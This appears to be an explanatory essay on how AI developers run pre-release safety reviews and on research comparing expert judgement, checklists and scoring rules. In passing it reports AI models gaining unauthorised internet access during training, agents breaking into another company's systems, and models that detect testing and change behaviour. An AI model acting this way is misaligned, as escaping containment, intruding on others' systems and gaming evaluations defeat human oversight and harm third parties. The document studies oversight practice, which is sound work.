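# Expert judgement and checklists in safety reviews before release

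## What a release review decides and how AI developers run one

In a release review, reviewers examine a system and decide whether to release it, restrict it or hold it back. Drug regulators, aircraft makers and software companies run such reviews. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a new model, and most of the reviewers work for the company that built it. The review takes place at a release gate, a point in development that the system may not pass until the reviewers approve it.

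Restricting a system means releasing it with conditions, such as limiting it to vetted customers or adding filters that block some requests. Holding it means keeping it back until the developer has fixed something, or for good. OpenAI did both in September 2026. It attached stronger safeguards to the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, as described in *Path to Astra*. It then dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over poor results in alignment tests, a decision that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covered in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

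Reviewers can err by approving a system they should have held (a miss) or by holding a system that was safe to release (a false hold). With the evidence fixed, they can make misses rarer only by accepting more false holds, so every verdict depends on a judgement, stated or not, about how harmful each error is. Suppose a miss does harm M, a false hold does harm H, and the reviewer thinks the system is unsafe with probability p. Holding does less expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p > H / (H + M). If a miss would do 99 times the harm of a false hold, the reviewer should hold whenever the chance that the system is unsafe is above 1%. Reviewers rarely have such precise numbers, but the formula explains how two competent people can agree about every test result and still vote differently. It also explains the appeal of restricting a release, which can reduce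 the harm from a miss without doing the full harm of a hold.

### Omissions and unlisted faults

Misses have two different causes. An omission is a known, required step that nobody carried out. For example, a mechanic who knows that tyres must be measured takes a phone call during a car's yearly inspection, then comes back and signs the form without measuring them. An unlisted fault is one that no item or test in the review was designed to find. Another car gets the complete inspection and passes every item, but later cuts out on long climbs in hot weather because the inspection doesn't test the car under similar conditions.

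A written list and a person who confirms each line may be enough to prevent omissions, and expertise adds fairly little to that task. A longer list helps catch faults the original missed only once somebody has thought of the missing item, and that person needs knowledge, time and a reason to look. Evidence that lists prevent omissions, such as a forgotten tyre measurement, is therefore of very little use in judging whether they catch unlisted faults, such as a car that stalls on hills.

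The boundary between an omission and an unlisted fault moves as developers add checks to their lists. On 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got limited access to the internet through a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report. If that configuration was already on a checklist and nobody checked it, this was an omission. If it was on no list, it was an unlisted fault. A developer that adds the check after learning of the incident and then skips it commits an omission.

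Reviewers can also miss a problem by running the right test badly, or by running it on a model that recognises the test and changes its behaviour.

### Six ways of reaching a verdict

Pattern recognition means judging a case by its resemblance to earlier cases, without comparing options step by step. A reviewer uses it when they read a test log and sense a problem they can't yet name. It is quick, and it can catch a fault that is not on the checklist, as long as the reviewer's earlier cases resemble the present one.

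A checklist is a written list of items that someone must do or confirm before work goes on. It is naturally suited to catching omissions. Whether it also helps people find faults that nobody has listed is a separate empirical question.

A threshold is a result, fixed in advance, that triggers a safeguard or blocks release. Fixing it early protects the decision from people who have a launch date to meet when the result comes in. The drawback is that someone has to choose the threshold before seeing the system.

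A scoring rule uses a fixed formula to turn several ratings or measurements into one verdict. For example, reviewers might rate five hazards from 0 to 3 and hold back any system with a total above 8. Reviewers who give the same ratings will therefore reach the same verdict.

Structured judgement keeps the separate ratings but has a person make the final decision. The reviewer rates each of the set questions before forming an overall view, which may differ from the total. The procedure rules out choosing a verdict first and filling in the ratings afterwards.

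A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries and stresses that the argument must be structured and defensible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as interchangeable with posing no unacceptable risk, so nobody has to prove that the risk is zero. A safety case splits its main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, is examining four such claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward subversion of safeguards, that strong tests do not bring subversion out, that the models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

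Bare checklists and safety cases treat missing evidence differently. A system passes a bare checklist if the reviewers find nothing wrong with it, whereas a safety case requires the developer to give a positive reason to believe each claim, and any gap counts against release. A safety case can include thresholds and checklists as evidence. The people who write it generally want the system to be released, and they can leave out a hazard as easily as people who write checklists can.

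### OpenAI: preset levels, then a holistic judgement

OpenAI sets out its own policy on severe risks in the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version). In May 2026 it added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains more fully how the company reaches a verdict.

Testing starts with a set of evaluations that OpenAI can run on every covered model. For each risk, the company has chosen in advance a level of performance that suggests the model may have entered a new risk tier. In cyber offence, for example, the top tier covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score is only a warning that the model may have it. Reviewers also weigh evidence that takes more resources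 to gather, such as red-teaming by human experts (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) and evaluations by third parties. The final finding is what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

OpenAI tilts that judgement towards caution in two ways. It treats the capability its testers draw out of a model as a lower bound, since users with better tools may get more. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Both practices make OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but more likely to hold back or restrict a model unnecessarily.

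OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, recommends the level and type of safeguards. Senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The later framework similarly bars deployment while the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

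This leaves a good deal to judgement. OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), but somebody still has to decide whether a particular set of safeguards is sufficient. The governance framework also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations around elections. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. Its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement.

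OpenAI has changed its practice considerably since July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new rule for alerts from the systems that monitor models. When an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Much like a safety case, the rule places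 the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

By November the company had extended the review to the whole life of a model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI distinguishes research, internal deployment (its own employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. Reviewing models this early makes sense because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any review of a public release could have caught it. OpenAI describes oversight more loosely than the stages, writing that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations.

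### Anthropic: from fixed levels to overall risk

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began with a more mechanical design. Early editions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels with specific lists of required controls. The question about a model's capabilities had a yes-or-no answer, and if the answer was yes, the company had to put the listed controls in place before continuing.

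Anthropic began retreating from that design in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, although the current text is usually described as the break. Version 2.0 replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic's reason was that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", meaning that they could overlook unlisted faults and cause false holds, or at least needless restrictions. Both are fair objections to any threshold that people set before they understand what they are measuring.

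Version 3.0, in February 2026, made the larger change. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that cover a model's capabilities, the ways it might cause harm, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. Capability thresholds remain in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, which calls for a "strong argument" at each threshold that the developer has contained the danger. Anthropic made the change partly because it found lists of controls for future models too rigid. It was also concerned that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, a concern that has little to do with the quality of evidence. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks every developer should do, and it does not commit to doing the latter alone.

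Yes-or-no thresholds are hard to define, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly trace to automation. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The earlier wording left unclear whether the threshold would be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it, so that the overall pace stayed level. In July, Anthropic decided that this would not count, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

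Anthropic also still uses fixed capability tiers in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy Californian law and other regulation. The company's Transparency Hub, a web page on its safety practices, describes this framework and names the outside bodies that have tested its models, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

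Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that can elect directors. The board and the Trust have to give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead leans heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers that other developers' models already pose.

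Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of any model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions. No test result automatically blocks a release under this policy. For highly capable models, Anthropic commits to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors can show strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

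This seems to reduce accountability, though how much is a matter of judgement. An outsider could check whether the company had followed its own rule when that rule set a fixed level and a list of controls, but now has to assess an overall argument. Anthropic notes that developers may differ widely on what a good argument looks like. The yearly outside audit it commissions covers only procedure.

### Google DeepMind

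Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, which are results meant to warn that a model is approaching a dangerous capability. Under the policy quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of developers' policies, the company draws up a response plan once a model reaches such a threshold, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve it. The policy gives three examples, all inside the company whose model is under review: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. It doesn't specify which council acts in a given case. On paper, a council approves the plan, whereas at OpenAI a comparable group makes a recommendation and management decides.

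### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to show evidence of safety earlier, by producing structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard when each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody saw at the previous one. This problem of unlisted faults affects every other method of review as well.

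The Wallstreetcn journalist 卜 describes OpenAI's procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The written case for a training run covers how training discourages misbehaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the run. A team member who did not write the case then writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to answer this report. Next the case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert within its time limit, the run pauses automatically. New information that might undermine the case, such as a newly discovered security vulnerability, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

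The dissent report is the most interesting part, because it makes it somebody's job to look for what the list left out. The value of the vetoes is harder to assess. Three reviewers who each notice a given flaw half the time would all miss it one time in eight if their judgements were independent. If they all reason the same way from the same document, they would all miss it half the time, and the second and third vetoes would add nothing. Senior managers of one company, reading one safety case, probably fall somewhere in between.

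These guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. The November post partly fills this gap by requiring a safety review before each stage and listing safety cases among the processes OpenAI has introduced.

Thresholds have returned in a proposal for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek trade-press report from December, OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. It would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories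 and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. The industry does not yet have the shared measurement that a shared threshold needs.

### Who can challenge management

In an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR compared three developers' policies. It found that they set conditions for halting development, but on accountability they stated only intentions to explore oversight by boards or third parties. As of late 2026, the developers have set up much more oversight, but most of it is still advisory, and the people being advised are free to disagree.

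At OpenAI the advisers are employees. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group rotates yearly, which a spokesperson defended as a way to balance continuity with fresh views, according to Obsolete's April 2025 article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The company's preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic risks, had by then lost two heads in under a year, according to the same article. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

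David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an essay in October that rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames the culture more than any missing rule and wants redundant protections like those at nuclear plants and busy airports. OpenAI answers that it keeps strengthening its practices. Robinson is one witness, though an unusually well-placed one, and his complaint is about whether people have the time to do what the procedure requires, which no framework document would show.

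Anthropic gives outsiders a more formal role. The Trust approves the choice of external reviewers, who may hold no financial interest in the company, and it can demand a review of any Risk Report. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that matters to the verdict. Reviewers normally receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. Their comments can embarrass Anthropic over a bad decision, but they are poorly placed to prevent one. Anthropic says it will try to have them do their work before the board and the Trust conduct their review.

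OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, who will work inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo's terms indicate how far the assessors can challenge OpenAI. Its team of six has four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits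 its conclusions.

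## Field studies of experienced people deciding under pressure

Much of the evidence on pattern recognition comes from interviews with experienced people about real emergencies. Laboratory psychologists have more often studied how volunteers choose from a fixed set of options. During the 1980s some researchers, several with US Army funding, studied people such as fire officers and nurses, and called the new field naturalistic decision making. In *Decision Making in Action*, Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993) define it as the study of how knowledgeable people make decisions when goals are ill-defined, conditions are changing and they must react in real time. A release review usually involves knowledgeable people and ill-defined goals, but rarely requires real-time reactions.

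### How researchers reconstruct a decision

These studies usually rely on a long interview about one difficult case. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), each fire officer picked an incident that had tested their command, ideally a recent one, and told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked what the officer had seen, heard and known at each point, and what else the officer could have done. Each interview took about two hours, and breaking the incident into decisions and sorting them by type took another three to seven.

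The researchers counted a decision point wherever a commander could have acted differently, even if the commander had never considered the alternative. Commanders often couldn't name an alternative. The interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested an option themselves.

Watching people at work avoids some of the problems of relying on their memory. Klein's team rode along on a few fire calls, but serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers on standby. Operating theatres are easier to observe because the difficult work happens at a known time and place. For *When surgeons face intraoperative challenges*, Cristancho, Vanstone and colleagues observed seven surgeons during operations and interviewed them afterwards.

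### Fire commanders rarely compared options

Klein's team interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years in the job, about 32 incidents containing 156 decision points. The team had expected commanders under time pressure to narrow the choice to two options and compare those. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but the commanders usually didn't compare options at all.

| How the commander decided | Ordinary incidents | Pumping-station fire | All decision points |
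|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation | 117 | 10 | 127 (81%) |
| Compared options | 10 | 8 | 18 (12%) |
| Constructed a new option | 7 | 4 | 11 (7%) |

Commanders made 78% of the decisions in under a minute. When they did compare options, they usually chose based on a single consideration, such as safety or time. One commander had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He chose to bring in a ladder rather than use what remained of the staircase because the ladder was safer.

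The 12% figure depends heavily on what counts as a decision. The researchers report that commanders had more than one option in mind at only 28 of the 156 points, and compared options at 16 of those (the table lists 18 comparisons). So commanders seldom saw a choice, but when they did, they compared the options more than half the time. The study is better evidence that experience keeps alternatives from coming to mind than that experts dislike comparing them. This could help or hurt a release reviewer, because an alternative that never comes to mind may be a foolish one or the safeguard that the release needed.

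### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model. The commander uses cues, such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof underfoot, to recognise a typical case, for example a fire climbing a vertical shaft. The commander then knows what to aim for, which cues to watch, what to expect next and how people normally respond.

If the commander has any doubt about the normal response, they run a mental simulation, imagining the action carried out in this particular place. If the imagined action works, they go ahead. If they foresee a difficulty, they adjust the plan, and if no adjustment helps, they drop it and consider the next most typical response. They never need to compare two plans.

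Experienced people normally judge a situation against a blend of many past cases. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), from Klein's training company, compares this to using a toaster, which people do without recalling a particular slice of bread. Klein's team looked for commanders who reasoned from one remembered incident and found only three examples. In one, a commander saw a billboard near a burning roof, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back.

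The model has three variants:

- **Simple match.** The commander recognises the situation and carries out the usual response without further thought.
- **Diagnosis.** The situation is unclear, so the commander imagines how it could have come about. Klein added this variant after the early versions of the model, but one of the 1988 incidents fits it well. A commander who had found a fire in a basement laundry chute later saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front of the building. He pictured the flames climbing the chute to the fourth floor and running along the corridor, and he switched from fighting the fire to searching for residents.
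- **Evaluation of an action.** The commander understands the situation but doubts the response. At a car crash, firefighters were shouting for hydraulic cutters, the standard tool. The commander saw that the roof supports had already snapped and wondered whether his crew could push the roof aside and lift the driver out. He imagined the lift at least twice, including how they would turn the victim and support his back, and then ordered it. It worked.

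Expectations are probably the part of the model that matters most for release reviews, because they let an expert notice a fault that isn't on a checklist. One officer led a crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was very hot yet strangely quiet. He didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, which he had never suspected. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein's team thought the mismatch between what he expected and what he observed had alerted him. He could notice the mismatch without a list of hazards that included basement fires, though he had to know how a room normally behaves when water reaches the flames. Only three of the 156 decisions depended on a mismatch of this kind, so the study is weak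 evidence of how often such warnings are right.

Taking the first workable option can also lead to mistakes. Another commander had to secure a semi-conscious woman hanging from a sign support over a highway. In under a minute he rejected a standard harness, a rescue strap and a novel way of using the strap, then settled on a ladder belt, which firefighters wear over heavy coats. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. A plain rope around her wrists would have held her. He realised this only afterwards, because crews no longer thought of ropes as rescue tools.

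### Nurses found signs that the textbooks lacked

In a study published in 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the same kind of interview with neonatal intensive care nurses. The nurses recognised infection in premature babies from cues that were missing from the textbooks. The research plan, recorded in the grant database Grantome, was to condense the interviews into a profile of nurses' decisions and have expert and novice nurses evaluate whether it was valid and useful. This is harder than describing how experts think, but if it succeeds, it turns one person's hunch into an item that a colleague can check.

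Some hunches are hard to turn into checklist items, though. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) examines necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of newborns. Its early signs are small changes that most babies in intensive care show at some point, so a checklist that raised the alarm at any one of them would do so constantly. Experienced nurses follow the signs over time and look for clusters, but the teaching literature gave new nurses little help in learning to do this.

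A release reviewer could face a similar difficulty with test logs. One odd refusal or unexplained tool call may mean nothing, but several over a week may be worth investigating. A checklist can include a reminder to look for trends, but it is hard to write down which trends are bad.

### Surgeons compare options much more often

Surgeons are probably a better guide to how release reviewers decide than fire commanders, because surgeons can often pause. Pauley, Flin and colleagues (2011), in *Surgeons' intraoperative decision making and risk management*, interviewed 24 consultant surgeons about operations they remembered. The surgeons described making the key decision by rapid intuition in 46% of cases and by deliberately comparing alternatives in 50%.

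Part of the gap between 12% and 50% comes from how the researchers counted. Pauley's team looked at the most important decision in each operation, whereas Klein's team counted every non-trivial decision point in an incident, many of them routine. People presumably think more about important decisions. Even so, 50% is large enough to undermine any general claim that experts don't compare options.

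Neither perceived time pressure nor whether the operation was an emergency made a difference to which approach the surgeons used. This is evidence against the view that people rely on recognition only when they are short of time. Pauley and colleagues suggest that personality and tolerance of risk play a part. If so, two reviewers with the same evidence and unlimited time might still approach the decision differently. With 24 surgeons, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of time pressure.

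*How do surgeons make intraoperative decisions?* (2007) describes four ways surgeons decide: recognising the situation, comparing options, following a rule and inventing a new solution. It also notes that very few studies had examined surgeons' thinking directly. These approaches can be combined. In *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients*, expert clinicians described recognising a bleeding patient partly from visible signs and partly from guidelines and the expectations of their group. Reviewers at an AI developer seem more likely to work this way than by intuition or rules alone.

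### What interviews about past incidents can't establish

People recalling a decision may unintentionally make it sound simpler than it was. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know what influenced their choices and offer plausible reasons instead. A commander who remembers that the answer "just came" may have forgotten spending a few seconds comparing options.

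The incidents are also far from a random sample, because officers mostly chose them for being recent, risky or unusual. Disappointing outcomes were a factor in only five of the 32, so the study is poorly suited to finding cases where officers confidently recognised a situation but were wrong. Klein's team did not formally check whether two coders would sort the same decision the same way, though colleagues reviewed each other's coding.

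Most importantly for a release review, Klein and colleagues studied how commanders decided and did not score whether they were right. They noticed some errors of judgement but calculated no error rate. Commanders recognised a familiar situation at 81% of decision points, but the study did not measure how many of those recognitions were correct.

The team had answers to several of these criticisms. They asked officers to recreate what they had seen and heard, rather than simply asking why they had acted. The interviewers first pressed for signs of rules, calculation and comparison, so an officer who wanted to please them would have reported more deliberation, but the officers firmly denied it. The team also chose hard cases, which should have made comparison look more common than it is in everyday work. These are good replies on how often commanders compare options, but they don't address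 accuracy. The team presented the model as a hypothesis drawn from the interviews and not yet proved.

Brain imaging offers a check that doesn't rely on memory. *Neuromonitoring Correlates of Expertise Level in Surgical Performers*, a systematic review, found one imaging study of surgical decisions that compared medical students, trainee surgeons and senior surgeons. They watched videos of gallbladder operations and considered what to do next. When the video didn't give the answer, the students showed more activity than both groups of surgeons in a brain region associated with uncertainty. This fits the idea that experience replaces laborious analysis with recognition, but less activity in that region doesn't necessarily mean the decision is correct.

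Woods and Klein (2016) argued in *Can We Trust Best Practices?* that rules of the form "if X, do Y" cover the easier part of a problem, since the hard part is often telling whether X has happened. Every firefighter knows to leave a building when the roof is about to collapse, but recognising that moment takes skill. Woods and Klein don't ask anyone to follow intuition blindly, and they want doctors to check theirs against the likely consequences of acting on it. They also doubt that most administrative staff develop sound intuition, because they seldom get frequent or accurate feedback, one of the two conditions that Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set for trusting intuition. Senior managers who approve releases get similarly little feedback.

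### From the fireground to the release gate

The most obvious difference between a fire commander and a release reviewer is how much time they have. A commander who stops to compare five plans may lose the building, but a reviewer normally has days or weeks and so lacks the best reason for skipping the comparison. The exceptions are alerts during training or internal use, such as those for which OpenAI gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a breach, though even 30 minutes is a long time in a fire.

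Release reviewers also have worse cues than fire commanders. Commanders see the smoke and feel the roof, whereas reviewers mostly read scores and summaries prepared by other people, about a model that may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The testers who read the transcripts are closest to the raw evidence, so their concerns have to reach whoever decides. At one factory fire, a captain on the roof reported that the fire was getting out of hand and the roof was becoming dangerous. The commander, who wasn't used to working with him, gave the report too little weight, and the captain had to climb down and repeat it face to face. Release reviewers should probably hear from testers directly, since a written summary can easily leave out what worried the tester.

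Fire commanders can also correct a mistake more easily than developers can. When a commander aims water at the source of a fire, the smoke should whiten within a minute, and if it doesn't, the commander can try something else. After a release, the signals are slower and less reliable. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo harm already done, and it can't recall a model whose weights the public has downloaded. *Decision Fatigue in the Attending Surgeon* describes surgeons deliberating more carefully over steps they cannot reverse, such as cutting through a critical structure. The same habit would suit reviewers, who could accept a quicker judgement on a small trial with vetted customers than on a release of weights.

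The pumping-station fire resembles a difficult release review much more closely than the other incidents do. A huge oil tank had ruptured and ignited. The firefighters came from six small towns, had no clear commander and had never seen a fire like it. They argued for two days, got little done and spent the third day planning. Recognition accounted for 10 of the 22 decision points in this fire, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. The chiefs took a week to contain the fire and succeeded largely because they eventually brought in consultants who had fought fires that large and quickly saw what to do.

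So decades of experience didn't make the chiefs experts on this fire. A reviewer who has approved twenty chatbots may be in the same position when the next model can break into computer networks. Outside assessors who have tested several developers' models could supply some of the missing experience if the new system resembles something they have seen. If a capability is new to everyone, no outside assessor will have that experience either.

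Green, McNaught and Saddington (2022), in *Engineering maintenance decision-making with unsupported judgement under operational constraints*, study maintenance managers who find an unexpected structural fault and must decide, often within hours, whether to continue, limit or stop operations. This decision is closer still to a release decision, since the options correspond closely to releasing a system, restricting it or holding it back. The managers tend to be generalists, and stopping an aircraft or a train service invites protest from the people who want to use it.

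Green and colleagues distinguish between snap responses, deliberation without help, and deliberation with specialist advice or formal analysis. Which of these is possible depends on the time and resources available. They use three cases from rail, aerospace and military aviation to argue that unaided judgement is fallible and that managers need more support, including pressure to justify their decisions. The cases were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they can't show how common it is. The three-way distinction is still useful because it separates reviewers who have no time to get advice from those who have time but don't ask.

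None of these studies followed AI safety or launch-review staff through a decision. *Decision Making in Action* opens with a product launch story that its contributors made up from several others, in which a computer company's marketing staff want to skip final tests to beat a rival and the developers refuse. Applying the fireground findings to release reviewers therefore means extrapolating from other trades.

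A direct study would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could interview reviewers within days of a release, rebuild the timeline, and ask what they noticed and which other verdicts they considered at each point. They could also score the judgements, which Klein's team did not do. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it already records its justification and the conditions under which that justification would fail. Researchers with access to those records could check a year later which of the reviewers' expectations had held.

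## Expert judgement compared with formulas and scoring rules

Klein's team recorded how fire commanders decided, but not how often they were right. An older line of research measures how often experts are right. The psychologist Paul Meehl started it in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that compared experts with formulas.

In these studies, researchers give an expert and a formula the same facts about a set of cases, such as applicants to a graduate school, and compare their predictions with what happened later. Grove and Meehl call the two approaches clinical and mechanical in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. "Clinical" covers any verdict people reach by thinking the facts over, alone or in a meeting, whether or not they work in medicine. OpenAI's "holistic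 judgment" on all the evidence about a model would count as clinical.

Both sides have the same facts, so the design tests only how well they combine them. It doesn't test who is better at gathering facts or noticing that an important one is missing. The results are therefore relevant to how reviewers should weigh the evidence they have, but hardly relevant to how they might find an unlisted fault.

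### What the comparisons found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the best-known summary, covers 136 studies of human health and behaviour. It found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the others the two were about equally accurate, and experts seldom did better. Grove and Meehl had earlier described formulas as almost invariably equal or superior to experts.

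Hiring and admissions are somewhat closer to a release decision, because a committee examines a file of mixed evidence and then accepts or rejects the candidate. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies with 25 samples. It excluded any comparison in which the formula used information the experts lacked, and in many cases the experts had more information than the formula. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

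| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The gap between formulas and experts is large for job performance and negligible for academic achievement other than grades. Under the strictest correction for overfitting (the tendency of a formula to fit chance features of the sample it came from), the formulas no longer did better than the experts on two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not do better on any. Before that correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 students whose teachers predicted their achievement better than a formula did. Even the formulas were far from good predictors. Their correlation of 0.44 with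 job performance leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

Another large body of evidence concerns predictions of violence and reoffending, where the harm from a miss is more like the harm from a bad release. In 2021 the psychologist Viljoen and co-authors wrote that it was unclear what evidence supported the common belief that formal tools predict these outcomes better than unaided judgement, and how good that evidence was. They found nine systematic reviews of the question and examined the 46 studies of unaided judgement that those reviews drew on.

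Viljoen and Goossens followed this in 2025 with a preregistered meta-analysis of 31 studies that directly compared risk assessment tools with unaided judgement. The studies contained 45,673 judgements. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgement did. The advantage held across populations and settings, and it remained after the researchers accounted for risk of bias.

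A scoring rule can outperform every expert and still be too weak to clear a system whose failure would be very harmful. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, an article for forensic psychologists, cites a 2012 meta-analysis covering 24,827 people. Among those rated high-risk for violence, 41% went on to commit a violent offence. Among those rated low-risk, about 9% did. If a miss does 99 times the harm of a false hold, a reviewer should hold any case with a risk above 1%. A reviewer using a tool like this would therefore have to hold every case, including the low-risk ones. The percentages depend partly on how common violence is in the group, but the problem is general.

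### Why simple rules do well

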